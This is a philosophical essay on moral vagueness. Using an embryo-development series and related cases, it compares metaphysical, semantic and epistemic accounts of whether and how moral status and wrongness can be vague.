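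Eklund objects to inferring a vague world from a fuzzy semantics. We could introduce a word "tall\*" that applies to degree 1 to anyone at least 190 cm tall, to degree 0 to anyone no taller than 180 cm, and to degree (*h* − 180)/10 to anyone whose height of *h* centimetres is in between. If degrees of truth make sense at all, we could use this word in a perfectly precise world. A realist therefore needs some other reason to think that the degrees belong to moral status itself. It is also unclear what could make the degree on day 150 exactly 0.5 and not 0.51. Smith later added semantic indeterminacy to the theory, so that a vague statement need not have a unique meaning. This makes the problem less serious, but a realist persuaded by Schoenfield will not want the answer to depend even partly on usage.

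### Whether candidate worlds are compatible with necessary moral truths

The candidate worlds in the embryo series differ only in who has full status. Supervenience seems to rule this out because, as formulated in *Moral supervenience*, it applies to things in different possible worlds as well as to things in the same one. So at most one of the candidate worlds is possible.

Perhaps a realist can count impossible worlds as candidates too, provided she adds that it is unsettled which candidate is the possible one. Candidate worlds are only descriptions, and a description can describe something impossible. This would not let in a world where two and two make five, because that world determinately misdescribes reality. The realist needs the addition because whatever is actual is possible. If it were settled that the day-160 world is impossible, it would be settled that it misdescribes reality,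 and it would no longer be a candidate.

Another response is to let the candidate worlds differ in some non-moral respect, so that all of them can be possible. Fred's case already does this, since it is unsettled whether he has certain cognitive capacities. The moral principle could be exact (whoever has those capacities has full status), and Fred's status would be indeterminate only because his capacities are.

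This response faces a problem with the embryo series. Cognitive capacities presumably depend on the arrangement of cells. If they necessarily do, two possible worlds with the same arrangement of cells cannot differ in cognitive capacities, and the original problem arises again for capacities. The response also doesn't cover all of Schoenfield's cases. In Amputations, the number of lives saved is exact and nothing else non-moral seems unsettled. Schoenfield also wanted to know how far morality itself is responsible for moral vagueness, and this response implies that it is not responsible at all.

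The remaining possibility is that it is unsettled which moral principles hold. Barnes and Williams do not discuss moral principles here, but their treatment of the continuum hypothesis supplies the method. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematical truths are necessary, so the hypothesis is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but perhaps it is indeterminate which. If it held in one possible world and failed in another, it would be contingent. Barnes and Williams avoid this by making the whole range of possibilities precise at once, not one world at a time. Each candidate is now a package containing a precise version of every possibility, and the hypothesis holds in all the possibilities in a package or in none of them.

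Moral principles can work in the same way. In one package, humans necessarily acquire full status at the stage of development they reach on day 140, in another at the stage they reach on day 150, and in a third at the stage they reach on day 160. Within each package the principle is necessary, and no two humans who are alike in every non-moral respect differ in status, so it is determinately true that moral truths are necessary and that supervenience holds. It is unsettled only which package is right. The objection that at most one of the original candidate worlds is possible is correct but harmless, because each package makes exactly one of them possible and it is unsettled which.

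Barnes and Williams's rules do not guarantee that a package will be uniform in this way. They require that each package contain one of the candidates for each possibility, and that each candidate appear in some package. The realist has to add that, within each package, the same moral principles hold across all possibilities.

The main drawback is that "necessarily p" no longer implies "determinately p". Barnes and Williams accept this and explain why the inference must be rejected. If it were valid, anything indeterminate would be neither necessary nor impossible, and so would be contingent. Still, many people think of necessary truths as the most settled truths there are, and the comparison with mathematics will not reassure anyone who thinks that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. It would also be indeterminate what is possible, since the packages differ on that.

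A realist may also want to know why basic moral principles are unsettled about these twenty days and no others. If indeterminacy is basic, there may be no explanation. Richardson argues that indeterminacy can derive from determinate facts, in which case the realist could look to those facts for an explanation. Despite these difficulties, the view that basic principles are unsettled fits Schoenfield's conclusion better than the other responses do, because it places the indeterminacy in morality itself.

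Wilson's account and the degree-based account avoid the clash. Two humans alike in every non-moral respect can both have a status without a level, or both have full status to degree 0.5. A realist who cannot accept unsettled necessary truths therefore has a reason to prefer one of these accounts, despite its problems.

### The charge that the idea makes no sense

Some philosophers reject all such theories because they do not think worldly vagueness is intelligible. Bertrand Russell argued in 1923 that only representations can be vague or precise. Michael Dummett called the idea of vague things "not properly intelligible". David Lewis held that the only intelligible account of vagueness places it in thought and language. His example was the Australian outback. There are many regions with slightly different borders, and nobody has chosen one of them as the referent of "the outback".

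Mark Sainsbury searched for a clear and substantive thesis that the world is vague and complained that he had not found one. He argued that it is not enough to say that the world is vague if it is vague whether some predicate applies to some object, because defenders of semantic and epistemic accounts also accept that there are borderline cases. Barnes's test avoids this difficulty because it excludes indeterminacy that better words or more knowledge would remove.

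Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, thinks Russell's objection is mostly about the word "vague". It is odd to call a mountain vague, but not to say that its boundary is fuzzy or blurred. Keil adds that if only representations can be precise, then people who insist that reality is precise make the same mistake as people who call it vague. The start of full moral status is a boundary in time, so it too might be fuzzy. But an unsettled moral fact is harder to picture than a blurred physical edge, and Keil's reply helps less with the moral case.

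Barnes and Williams argue that anyone with the ordinary, neutral notion of indefiniteness can understand the suggestion that the world is sometimes its source. They see no reason why a notion must be definable in simpler terms to be intelligible. Some philosophers likewise treat tense or possibility as basic.

Eklund tests this defence with a parody in which a philosopher claims that the world is metaphysically *ambiguous*, and tells puzzled listeners that they already understand both "ambiguous" and what it is for something to have its source in the world. Nobody should find this persuasive, so defenders of metaphysical indeterminacy need to explain why their case is better. Barnes and Williams reply that ambiguity is plausibly linguistic by definition, whereas a semantic theory of indeterminacy is a substantive claim that could be false. That seems right, because a person can intelligibly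 wonder whether indeterminacy always comes from language, but it is hard to wonder the same about ambiguity.

Eklund agrees that worldly indeterminacy is intelligible. He doubts that worldly *vagueness* is, meaning the kind of indeterminacy that gives rise to sorites arguments, as the embryo series does. Barnes and Williams answer that borderline cases are usually taken to be cases of indeterminacy, and that if a theory of those cases also explains the sorites, no separate mystery about vagueness remains. Philosophers who explain the sorites in some other way can resist this answer, but Lewis could not easily have done so, because he too explained vagueness through indeterminacy. Gareth Evans's proof that identity cannot be vague is a different sort of challenge, because Evans treats the idea as intelligible and tries to derive a contradiction from it.

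### Quantum mechanics

Physics may offer an actual example. In standard quantum mechanics, a particle in a superposition of positions has no definite position. The Kochen–Specker theorem of 1967 makes it hard to attribute this to our ignorance, because it shows that, on certain assumptions, a system cannot have precise values for all its measurable quantities at once. Chibeni (2024) argues in *What is ontic vagueness?* that the usual ways of dismissing vague objects look much weaker when our account of objects comes from quantum rather than classical physics.

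This is awkward for Barnes and Williams, because their candidate worlds are complete and precise. In *Deep Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2011), Skow holds that there can be indeterminacy even where no complete precise description is possible. Calosi and Wilson argue that theories like Barnes and Williams's cannot handle quantum indeterminacy on several interpretations of the physics, and that Wilson's account can. In *Metaphysical Indeterminacy in the Multiverse* (2021), they also find indeterminacy in a leading version of the many-worlds interpretation, which might seem to rule it out.

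The physics does not settle the matter, however. *The Representation and Determinable Structure of Quantum Properties* offers another reading, on which quantities that supposedly exclude one another are more and less specific versions of a single property. And if quantum indeterminacy is real, it shows that the world can be indeterminate, but it doesn't follow that morality is. A particle's lack of a definite position has no obvious connection with sorites series, and nobody suggests that the human at day 150 is in a superposition of having full status and lacking it.

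## The view that the vagueness lies in language

Most philosophers accept a semantic account of the vagueness of "bald". Extending it to "wrong" and "full moral status" would avoid the need for a theory of unsettled moral facts. Schoenfield argues that robust realists cannot do this, because nothing seems able to make a stable term vague in a purely semantic way. Sud agrees that moral terms are stable but thinks robust realists can still treat their vagueness as semantic. He notes that "conscious", like "person", also appears to be stable and vague, so the issue reaches beyond ethics.

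Sud poses the problem as a challenge to find a theory of reference on which moral terms are stable and their vagueness is purely semantic. Stability is harder to achieve for a vague word than for a precise one, because a vague word has a range of candidate referents and Sud counts it as stable only if the whole range stays the same. A precise word only has to keep its one referent. Suppose "full moral status" is undecided between boundaries at days 140, 150 and 160. For the term to be stable, it would have to be undecided between the same three boundaries in a community that was a little more willing to attribute full status on day 145.

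The semantic account also commits a realist to the existence of many precise moral properties, because it holds that moral words are indeterminate between them. Sud accepts this for the sake of argument, since it has nothing to do with stability. The precise properties might all be fundamental, or they might depend on a few fundamental moral properties that a completed moral theory would describe.

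### How usage can leave reference alone

A word can keep its reference through a change in usage for two reasons. On some theories, the things to which people apply a word help fix its reference, but something else outweighs them. Sud calls this trumping. According to reference magnetism, for example, being an electron is so natural a property that a few misapplications of "electron" would not change the word's reference. On other theories, it makes no difference which things people apply the word to, because some other feature of its use fixes the reference. Sud calls this impotence.

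A theory of reference can also leave reference undecided in two ways. Any such theory supplies a criterion, and a word refers to whatever meets it. Several candidates may meet the criterion equally well, or the criterion may itself be vague, so that it is indeterminate which candidate meets it. Suppose that "Kilimanjaro" refers to the piece of rock that someone pointed at when naming the mountain. No fact about the pointing picks out one piece of rock down to the last pebble. David Lewis noticed a similar vagueness in reference magnetism, which has no exact rate at which naturalness makes up for a poor fit with usage.

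Schoenfield's objection to reference magnetism concerned a theory that combines trumping with ties, which a small change in usage can break. A vague criterion helps a little, but not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the day-140 boundary scores 10 for naturalness and 5 for fit with usage, while the day-160 boundary scores 9 and 6. Let the total score be

*w* × naturalness + fit,

where *w* is the weight that naturalness receives. The day-140 boundary wins if *w* is above 1, and the day-160 boundary wins if *w* is below 1. If every weight from 0.9 to 1.1 is acceptable, it is indeterminate which boundary "full moral status" refers to. Should the fit of the day-160 boundary rise to 6.05, this will still be indeterminate. But if it rises to 6.2, the day-160 boundary wins on every acceptable weight and the vagueness is gone.

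Sud therefore needs a theory on which a word's reference does not depend on which cases people apply it to, and he chooses a form of conceptual role semantics. Schoenfield discussed Wedgwood's version, which connects "better than" with preference. Sud mostly follows J. R. G. Williams, who connects "wrong" with blame. People who accept that an act is wrong go on to blame whoever did it, and "wrong" refers to the property that makes this inference most rational. It does not refer to the property of being disapproved of by Donald Trump, for example, because it would be less rational to blame people for doing what he disapproves of. The theory considers what people do after judging an act wrong, not which acts they judge wrong.

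### Two kinds of wrongness

Suppose it is indeterminate whether it is wrong to cut off an innocent bystander's arm to save five people. Sud imagines two precise properties, wrong1 and wrong2. This amputation has wrong1 but lacks wrong2, and we can suppose that the two properties agree about every clear case. His explanation of the vagueness then runs as follows:

1. "Wrong" refers to whichever property makes it most rational to go from "That act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it.
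2. Neither wrong1 nor wrong2 is determinately better than the other at making this inference rational.
3. So it is indeterminate which of them "wrong" refers to, and therefore indeterminate whether the amputation is wrong.

Suppose a community calls the amputation wrong without hesitation. Its members still blame people for doing what they call wrong, so their word has the same role as ours. Their confidence about this one case doesn't make wrong1 a better basis for blame than wrong2. It is therefore indeterminate which of these properties their word refers to, just as it is for ours, which is what the challenge required.

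The explanation also applies to the embryo series if "full moral status" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to refuse to kill a being even to save several others. A property that begins on day 140 and another that begins on day 160 may both fit that description. It would be surprising if one of them determinately fit it better, and a survey of opinion about day 150 could not change that.

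Step 2 is plausible, but it covers two possibilities with different consequences. One is that wrong1 and wrong2 are exactly tied, which Schoenfield did not consider when she discussed conceptual role semantics. But if the day-140 and day-160 properties are equally good reasons for refusing to kill, someone deciding about day 150 could conclude that either policy is fine. That looks like a settled permission to follow the laxer policy, and people who are torn about day 150 do not usually think that the killing is plainly permissible. A defender could reply that the tie is between two general policies, and that such a tie does not show that both are acceptable in every case where they differ.

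The other possibility is that it is indeterminate which property makes the inference most rational. Sud suggests that this might be because "blame" is vague, since people could make it precise in different ways. Schoenfield's discussion of Wedgwood offers an answer. She argues that more exact rules of practical reasoning would not show how many lives justify an amputation. An exact definition of blame does not seem to show this either.

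Sud's other suggestion is that "rational" is vague. He means substantive rationality, which concerns what people have good reason to do and not just whether their attitudes are consistent. But "rational" in this sense looks much like a moral word. If it is shifty, the anthropologist can run another survey, this time about "rational", and Cheryl can use it to work out which property "wrong" refers to and so whether the abortion is wrong. If it is stable, Sud has to explain how it can be both stable and semantically vague, which is the challenge he started with. Using conceptual role semantics again would mean explaining what "rational" refers to in terms of which referent makes certain inferences most rational.

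Sud anticipates part of this worry. He says he is only describing a consistent set of views on which moral vagueness is semantic, and that this set can include the view that the vagueness of "rational" is semantic too. This is a fair reply to Schoenfield if she claims that realists have no alternative to worldly vagueness, but it does little to help a realist decide whether the alternative is true.

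### Testing the test for worldly vagueness

Schoenfield's premises A and B led from conceptual role semantics back to worldly vagueness. On these premises, a perfect language needs words for whatever makes the rules of practical reasoning valid, and those words are imprecise if it is indeterminate what makes the rules valid.

Sud objects that a language can have words for all the fundamental properties and still be vague for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. For example, the inventors of a language might stipulate that one of the words "elecuark" and "quarton" refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but never say which refers to which. It would then be indeterminate whether "Every electron is an elecuark" is true. The indeterminacy would arise because the inventors left part of their language unfinished, not because anything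 about electrons or quarks is unsettled.

Sud concludes that Barnes's test should consider only languages in which it is determinate what each word refers to. On his version, there is worldly vagueness if and only if some claim is indeterminate in such a language that has words for all and only the fundamental properties. Premises A and B show at most that speakers might have moral words with undecided referents, not that any moral claim would be indeterminate in that language.

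Schoenfield could object that the elecuark language was never perfect in her sense, because a perfect language can completely describe how things fundamentally are, and nobody can determinately say in the elecuark language that there is an electron in the room. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't save her argument. If indeterminate reference disqualifies the elecuark language, it also disqualifies a language in which it is indeterminate whether "wrong" refers to wrong1 or wrong2. She would have to show that some moral claims must remain indeterminate even in a language with no such words.

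She could also point out that the elecuark language is easy to repair, since its inventors need only finish the stipulation. If every perfect language had moral words with undecided referents, no such repair would be possible in ethics, and that might seem enough for vagueness in the world. Sud answers that this reply assumes somebody must be able to speak a perfect language. A language can be an abstract pairing of words with referents, even if no one ever uses it. In one such language, "wrong1" refers to wrong1 because the two are paired, and its meaning does not depend on facts about blame. Conceptual role semantics explains how the words people speak get their reference, so it does not apply to this language.

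The point seems right even apart from ethics. Probably no human community could speak a language with a separate word for every exact pattern of hair loss. If only spoken languages counted, people's inability to draw such fine distinctions could look like evidence that the world is vague. Sud adds that Barnes mentions all-knowing speakers when she introduces the idea but not when she states it carefully. In the careful statement, Barnes asks only whether the most fundamental description of the world includes indeterminate sentences.

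Sud thinks Schoenfield's argument would have a gap even if a perfect language had to be a spoken one. Schoenfield assumes the moral words in a perfect language have the same role as the English ones, but they may not. If there are only a few fundamental moral properties, and wrong1, wrong2 and the rest depend on them, the words for the fundamental properties might get their reference from their place in a moral theory, or from the lack of any equally natural property nearby. The vagueness of "wrong" would then give no more reason to think these words are vague than the vagueness of "bald" gives to think the vocabulary of physics is vague.

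If instead wrong1, wrong2 and all their neighbours are fundamental, speakers of a perfect language could respond slightly differently to each. They might blame someone slightly more severely for an act that is wrong2 than for one that is only wrong1, and each word would then have its own precise role. Sud admits that it is hard to believe anyone could speak this language, because no real speaker could notice such small differences. He concedes that Schoenfield's conclusion follows for someone who insists on a spoken language, denies that there are a few fundamental moral properties, and denies that any speakers could make such fine distinctions. But he adds that this person's reasons would no longer have much to do with the stability of moral words in English.

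Ali Abasnezhad's *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2023) similarly argues that Schoenfield's case against stable semantic accounts presupposes the claim in dispute, that moral words that are vague in our imperfect languages are also vague in a perfect one. PhilArchive lists more than thirty works that cite Schoenfield's article, including Abasnezhad's, but no reply by Schoenfield to any of her critics.

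Her best answer may be to ask whether the precise language leaves anything out. On day 150, its speakers can report that the human in the incubator has the property that begins on day 140 and lacks the one that begins on day 160. They may still ask which of these properties requires them to refuse to kill. If there is a further moral fact about this, a language that omits it is incomplete. If that fact is unsettled, a word for it will have borderline cases even if the word's reference is perfectly determinate, and the vagueness will then be worldly by Sud's version of the test.

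Sud has to say that there is no further fact of this kind. On his picture, morality contains many precise properties, and once we have listed the ones an act has, only questions about words such as "wrong", "blame" and "rational" remain. Schoenfield's realist is likely to think of wrongness as a single property, and to think it is sometimes unsettled whether an act has it. Both pictures are coherent, and the behaviour of the English word "wrong" does not decide between them. Sud therefore seems to have shown that stability alone does not force a robust realist to accept vagueness in the world, though he has not shown that a realist should find his picture more attractive.

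### Replies to the anthropologist

Other philosophers defend the semantic account by denying that moral terms are stable. In *Shifty semantics and slippery slopes*, Domosławski (2022) sets out a general reason to expect all words to be shifty. Large changes in how people use a word change what it means, and any large change is made up of many small ones, so it is natural to suppose that each tiny change in usage shifts the meaning slightly.

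If this applies to moral words, then "permissible" is shifty after all. But the reasoning is not conclusive. The meaning has to change at some point between one usage and a very different one, but it could change all at once, after a long period in which usage changed and the reference did not. Conceptual role semantics also distinguishes applying a word to new cases from giving it a new role. If people slowly stopped blaming anyone for what they called "wrong", the word might well come to mean something else. This would not show that its meaning changes when they keep blaming people but become slightly more lenient about amputations.

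Anyone who accepts that "permissible" is shifty has to answer Schoenfield's story about an anthropologist, whose survey of usage seemed to let Cheryl discover whether an abortion at 150 days was permissible. Abasnezhad objects that the story presupposes that linguistic data can determinately resolve moral indeterminacies. If a case is indeterminate, the data may contain nothing that resolves it.

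This is right about cases that usage leaves open. But in Schoenfield's story, usage settles the case and Cheryl does not know it. Schoenfield notes that if the reference of "permissible" depends on subtle facts about how millions of people speak, it is no surprise that someone could reasonably be unsure about an abortion that is determinately permissible. She needs only one possible case like this, so Abasnezhad would have to explain why there could not be one, or why a survey would not help with it.

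John Hawthorne offers an explanation of the second sort. He defends the epistemic account in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, but his point is equally useful to defenders of a shifty semantic account. According to Wen, Hawthorne objects to the assumption that if a survey reveals what property a word names, it also reveals which acts have that property. For example, a survey might establish that people use "heatwave" for three days in a row above 30 degrees, but we would still need temperature readings to find out whether there is a heatwave.

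Cheryl already has something like the thermometer reading, since she knows that the fetus is 150 days old. If she learns from the survey that "permissible" names a property that abortions have only before day 155, she can infer that the abortion is permissible. Hawthorne's point is more persuasive if the candidate properties are irreducibly moral, as many robust realists think. Cheryl might then learn which of two very similar moral properties her community's word refers to, and still need moral insight to tell whether the abortion has that property.

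Schoenfield could respond by giving Cheryl that insight in advance, so that she already knows the abortion has one of the two similar properties and lacks the other. According to the shifty account, she then only has to find out which of them her community calls "permissible", and the anthropologist can tell her. I think most people who share Schoenfield's reaction to the original story would still find it strange for this to end her agonizing. If it does still seem strange, Hawthorne's point has moved the problem without solving it.

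Wen replies that usage does not completely determine reference, beginning with an example from Tyler Burge. A patient who sincerely calls the pain in his thigh "arthritis" is mistaken, because in his community the word means a condition of the joints. The example shows that other people's usage helps to fix what his words mean, but not that usage alone fixes it. Wen compares this to global warming, where humans contribute to the rise in temperatures but do not control how far they rise.

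The comparison also suggests what is wrong with the reply, since people can measure the climate without controlling it. Cheryl likewise needs only to find out what "permissible" refers to, not to control it. If she cannot find this out from usage alone, something else must help fix the reference. If that is something non-moral, such as the history of the word, then a historian and the anthropologist could together settle her moral question without any moral knowledge. If it is a moral fact, such as which property deserves a certain role in practical reasoning, then a survey would not be enough. But the account would then be closer to the stable ones, and Wen would need to explain why small changes in usage still shift the reference.

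A defender of the shifty account might accept that linguistic evidence can bear on ethics. Martin Peterson argues in *Moral Rightness Comes in Degrees* (2022) that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. He assumes that meaning tracks use, so if an overwhelming majority of competent speakers often call acts "a bit right and a bit wrong", this is evidence that rightness and wrongness come in degrees. But his method is less surprising than that of Cheryl, the anthropologist, because he uses evidence about speech to learn what kind of concept rightness is, whereas she uses it to reach a verdict on a particular abortion.

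None of these replies addresses moral twin earth cases, in which the shifty account seems to leave two communities talking past each other about an amputation. A defender could say that the communities still disagree about whom to blame, even if both their sentences are true. But a robust realist will want to say that at least one community is mistaken about the amputation itself, and the shifty account makes that harder to say.

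### How much realism a shifty account can keep

Wen also offers a positive theory, which combines supervaluationism, a standard logic for semantic vagueness, with an account of how words change their reference. In this logic, a sentence is "super-true" if it is true on every precisification and "super-false" if it is false on every one. "Aborting at 1 day is permissible" is super-true. "Aborting at 150 days is permissible" is true on some precisifications and false on others, so it is neither, and Wen holds that it has no truth value.

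Wen's account of reference adapts a theory of names by Gareth Evans, who also wrote the proof about vague identity. On this theory, speakers associate a name with a body of information, like a file they can all add to. The name refers to whatever is the main source of the information or, in Wen's version, to whatever matches the dominant part of the file. "Madagascar" is supposed to have once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo reportedly misunderstood what sailors had told him, other people added descriptions of an island to the file, and eventually the name referred to the island. Wen warns that philosophers have repeated this story without checking the history, but it still illustrates how the mechanism is meant to work.

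"Permissible" could shift in a similar way. One speaker applies it to abortions at 150 days, another to killing one person to save a thousand. When enough such judgments accumulate, the reference changes. Speakers cannot predict when this will happen or what the new referent will be, which is part of what Wen means by saying that they lack control. Unlike Wen's theory, Sud's does not allow small changes in usage to add or remove candidate referents.

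The theory has its own difficulties. Wen's examples of people who make "permissible" precise are a philosopher who supports abortion and an activist who opposes it. These two disagree about morality, and neither need think the word is vague. If every sincere moral opinion counted as a precisification, almost every controversial moral claim would lack a truth value, including claims that one side gets badly wrong. Wen needs some limit on which opinions count, and a robust realist will want moral facts to help set it.

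Wen also accepts that a word could end up with no referent. Evans imagined villagers whose file on "Goldilocks" mixes up information about a girl and her twin sister, so that it matches neither. Wen thinks that if this happened to "permissible", the result would be the kind of truth-value gap that supervaluationists expect. But a word without a referent would create gaps everywhere, so "Aborting at 1 day is permissible" would lack a truth value along with the sentence about day 150, and the difference between clear and borderline cases would disappear.

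Wen then asks whether moral realists can accept the theory, and divides realism into three theses. The first is that moral words aim to refer to moral properties, so that moral sentences can be true or false. The second is that some moral sentences are true. The third is that moral facts are as robust as ordinary non-moral facts. Wen sees no conflict between the theory and the first two theses but finds the third harder to accommodate. "Water" refers to H₂O whatever people call "water", and a robust realist may expect the reference of "permissible" to be fixed just as firmly.

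One of Wen's responses is that usage affects only vague words, and only slightly, so precise moral words are safe. This does little to help a realist with day 150, where the word is vague. Another response draws on Philippa Foot, who held that what is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is. If human moral language had been radically different, humans would probably have been very different creatures, with a morality of their own. But the members of Liberal differ from us only in being slightly more relaxed about how long a parent may look away from a child.

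Wen's last response is to give up the robustness thesis and settle for "minimal" moral realism, on which saying that it is a fact that genocide is wrong adds nothing to saying that genocide is wrong. Wen admits that this allows theories on which moral facts depend on people's minds, and that robust realists will probably find the shifty account hard to accept. This response is hardly an objection to Schoenfield, because she claims only that *robust* realists must place moral vagueness in the world.

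Wen may concede too much. As Schoenfield says, a shifty account is consistent with the letter of realism. People could have used the word "water" for some other liquid without affecting any water, and they could likewise have used "permissible" for something else without affecting what is permissible. A robust realist can therefore keep both the moral facts and the shifty account if she is willing to say that Cheryl could learn something from the survey and that the members of Liberal are talking about a slightly different subject. The drawback is how she then has to describe deliberation and disagreement.

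Someone who finds both the stable and the shifty accounts unconvincing could also question whether moral terms are vague. A speaker at Oxford's Ockham Society (2024) concluded that they are not, arguing that moral terms are stable and that most prominent theories of vagueness have trouble with stable terms. Sud's theory is a reason to doubt that the trouble is so general. And if "full moral status" is not vague, then, given classical logic, there is a sharp boundary somewhere in the embryo series, and the speaker still has to explain why nobody can find it.

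## The view that there is a sharp boundary nobody can know

If the epistemic account, or epistemicism, is right about "full moral status", the embryo series has a first day of full status, just as it has a first day on which the human weighs more than a kilogram. The difference is that nobody can find out on which day full status begins.

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, compares the usual idea of a vague concept to a blurred shadow, which has a real band of half-shade between dark and light. An epistemicist thinks the shadow has a sharp edge and looks blurred only because our eyesight is limited.

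The main reason to accept such a surprising view is that it leaves classical logic alone. The following argument adapts one about Darryl's diversions from John Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022):

1. The human lacks full status on day 1.
2. The human has full status on day 270.
3. So it is false that whenever the human lacks full status on one day, the human also lacks it on the next.
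4. So there is a day on which the human lacks full status, followed by a day on which the human has it.

Anyone who accepts 1 and 2 but not 4 has to give up a standard rule of inference. Intuitionists, for example, reject the step from 3 to 4. Epistemicists keep the rules and bivalence, and they can accept 4 at face value. Supervaluationists and Barnes and Williams also accept 4, but they add that no particular day is determinately the one.

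Critics usually object that people's messy habits of speech could not fix so exact a line. Williamson holds that meaning depends on use, but that no algorithm derives meaning from use. If so, our failure to see how usage fixes a boundary does not show that there isn't one. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, points out that nonclassical theories are also committed to semantic boundaries that nobody can know. For instance, a theory with a third truth value seems to need a point at which sentences stop being true and take the third value instead. MacFarlane still thinks epistemicism can be resisted, but only with a theory of meaning that has no unknowable boundaries.

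### Why nobody could know the boundary

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance about "bald" carries over to moral status. It depends on the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning roughly that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong. Suppose, with an invented boundary, that a researcher is thinking about the human at day 150:

1. Given how people actually use "full moral status", it refers to a property that humans acquire on day 150.
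2. The researcher judges that the human has full moral status on day 150, and this is true.
3. People could easily have used the phrase very slightly differently, and it would then have referred to a property that humans acquire on day 151.
4. The researcher would not have noticed the difference and would have made the judgment in the same words, which would then have been false.
5. A judgment that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

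No slight change in usage would make "The human has full moral status on day 270" false, so the researcher can know that it is true. The explanation therefore predicts that we are ignorant only in cases near the boundary. It applies to humans but not to every possible mind, since Williamson allows that creatures with far greater powers might know the answer in cases that are borderline for us.

Step 5 needs a stronger principle than it may seem to. The researcher claims that a human at day 150 has a certain property, which happens to begin on day 150. That claim could hardly have been false, but the words used to make it could easily have expressed a falsehood. Williamson therefore needs knowledge to require safety from this kind of error as well. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, challenge this part of the explanation. They assume for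 most of the paper that vague words have sharp cut-offs, but still find Williamson's account of our ignorance unsatisfactory.

An epistemicist still needs an explanation of our ignorance because, as Magidor and Kearns note, it answers two standard objections. The first is that if the boundaries existed, we would be able to say where they are. The second is that ignorance is too common to be what vagueness consists in. For example, nobody knows how many stars there are, but "How many stars are there?" is not a vague question. An epistemicist therefore has to say what is special about our ignorance of day 150.

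### Schoenfield's case against epistemic accounts

Schoenfield argues that no existing explanation of this special ignorance suits a robust realist. Step 3 of Williamson's explanation requires moral words to be shifty, and she thinks the anthropologist's survey gives realists reason not to accept that.

In Roy Sorensen's version of epistemicism, which does not rely on shifts in meaning, some borderline claims are true although nothing in the world makes them true. He thinks we know contingent truths through causal connections with whatever makes them true. If nothing makes it true that a certain man is bald, we have nothing to be connected to, so we cannot know that he is bald.

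Schoenfield has three objections to using this account in ethics. First, Mark Jago has argued that vagueness can deprive only contingent truths of truthmakers, whereas basic moral truths are plausibly necessary. Second, realists do not usually think that people learn moral truths by causal contact with anything, so the lack of a truthmaker would not explain moral ignorance. Third, Sorensen's view implies that nobody could know the truth about day 150 even in principle, and some philosophers think a moral truth cannot be unknowable in this way. Schoenfield admits that this last point is controversial. Robust realists have a further reason to be wary of the account, because moral properties that belong to the deep structure of the world seem like the sort of thing that would make moral claims true.

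The other substitute is Wylie Breckenridge and Ofra Magidor's account of arbitrary reference. When a mathematician says "Let *n* be a natural number", perhaps *n* refers to one particular number, although nothing explains why it refers to that one and nobody can tell which one it is. Vague words might work the same way. Schoenfield describes this as a reference lottery, in which a vague word gets one of its candidate boundaries by luck.

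If there was a lottery among days 140, 150 and 160, it may be possible in principle to discover the winner. Cheryl could then settle a moral question by learning the result of a lottery about a word, which is no more plausible than settling it with a survey. Schoenfield asks why the result should motivate anyone to do anything. If the winner can't be discovered, there are again moral truths that nobody could know. Magidor and Kearns, who have some sympathy for the account, acknowledge that it also doesn't explain what is distinctive about vagueness. The account applies equally to the mathematician's *n*, which is not vague.

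Schoenfield has a strong case against Sorensen's account and the lottery, which fit ethics badly for reasons that have little to do with the anthropologist. Her case against Williamson depends almost entirely on whether a survey could help Cheryl.

### Hawthorne's defence

Hawthorne argues that it could not, and that Schoenfield has misunderstood the view. If an anthropologist could resolve a borderline case, we would be ignorant about it only because we didn't know enough about how people talk. On Williamson's view, someone could know all the facts about usage and the surroundings and still be unable to work out what a word means, even if those facts together fix its meaning.

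To work out the answer from the anthropologist's folders, Cheryl would need to know a conditional such as "If people use 'permissible' in these ways and Darryl's physical situation is like this, then it is permissible for Darryl to look away for 31 seconds", with every detail filled in. Even if this sentence is necessarily true, the word "permissible" in its last part could easily have had a slightly different meaning, which would have made the whole sentence false. So by Williamson's standard, nobody can know that it is true. Cheryl may learn from the folders that the first part is true, but she cannot infer the last part from it.

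This reply is better than the one about heatwaves, which assumed for the sake of argument that a survey could reveal which property "permissible" refers to. It also shows that epistemicists have an advantage over other defenders of shifty terms, because they have a principled reason to deny that expert philosophers of language could work out the boundary from the data.

A referee asked Hawthorne whether Schoenfield's worry would return if a being with powers far beyond ours did the research. Hawthorne replies that the being would have to know the physical world in astonishing detail, as well as exactly how reference depends on it. If this being announced that the property expressed by "permissible" applies to the abortion, Cheryl would rightly consider the question settled. I doubt that this removes the worry for a robust realist. The being can work out, as we cannot, which of many similar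 properties a word refers to, but it still seems odd that Cheryl needed to know this.

Hawthorne also asks how Cheryl should spend the night. If she knows the case is borderline, she knows she will not find the answer, so she has little reason to deliberate for long. But she can reasonably fear that the abortion is impermissible, or assign some probability to that.

### A boundary that does not depend on usage

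A sharp moral boundary might instead exist because of what morality is like. Pruss (2022), in *Vagueness and moral obligation*, suggests that a robust realist should take this possibility seriously. For such a realist, moral obligation has a central role in our lives that nothing else could play, whereas ordinary epistemicism and the semantic account both require many properties that would fit our words about equally well, which makes the exact location of the boundary a verbal matter. Since Pruss also refuses to give up classical logic, the remaining option is a sharp boundary that is set by the unique role of obligation and is probably beyond human knowledge. Pruss says that one could call this "non-standard epistemicism" or the denial of vagueness, and that the choice of name may itself be merely verbal.

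Hawthorne discusses a similar view, "classical magnets", on which "permissible" stably refers to one highly natural property whose limits we cannot detect. Dougherty had presented this as one way of explaining moral vagueness by ignorance. Its advantage is that messy usage does not have to fix the boundary by itself, because the structure of the world mostly fixes it. But Hawthorne replies that if Williamson is right about what vagueness is, "permissible" is not vague on this view. Our ignorance of whether Darryl may look away for 31 seconds would be much like our inability to see the length of a rod to the nearest nanometre.

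Schoenfield accepts that a realist can hold this view, though she counts it as denying that there is any moral vagueness. Day 150 would then only look like a borderline case. Someone who wants robust realism without indeterminacy in the world may be willing to accept that.

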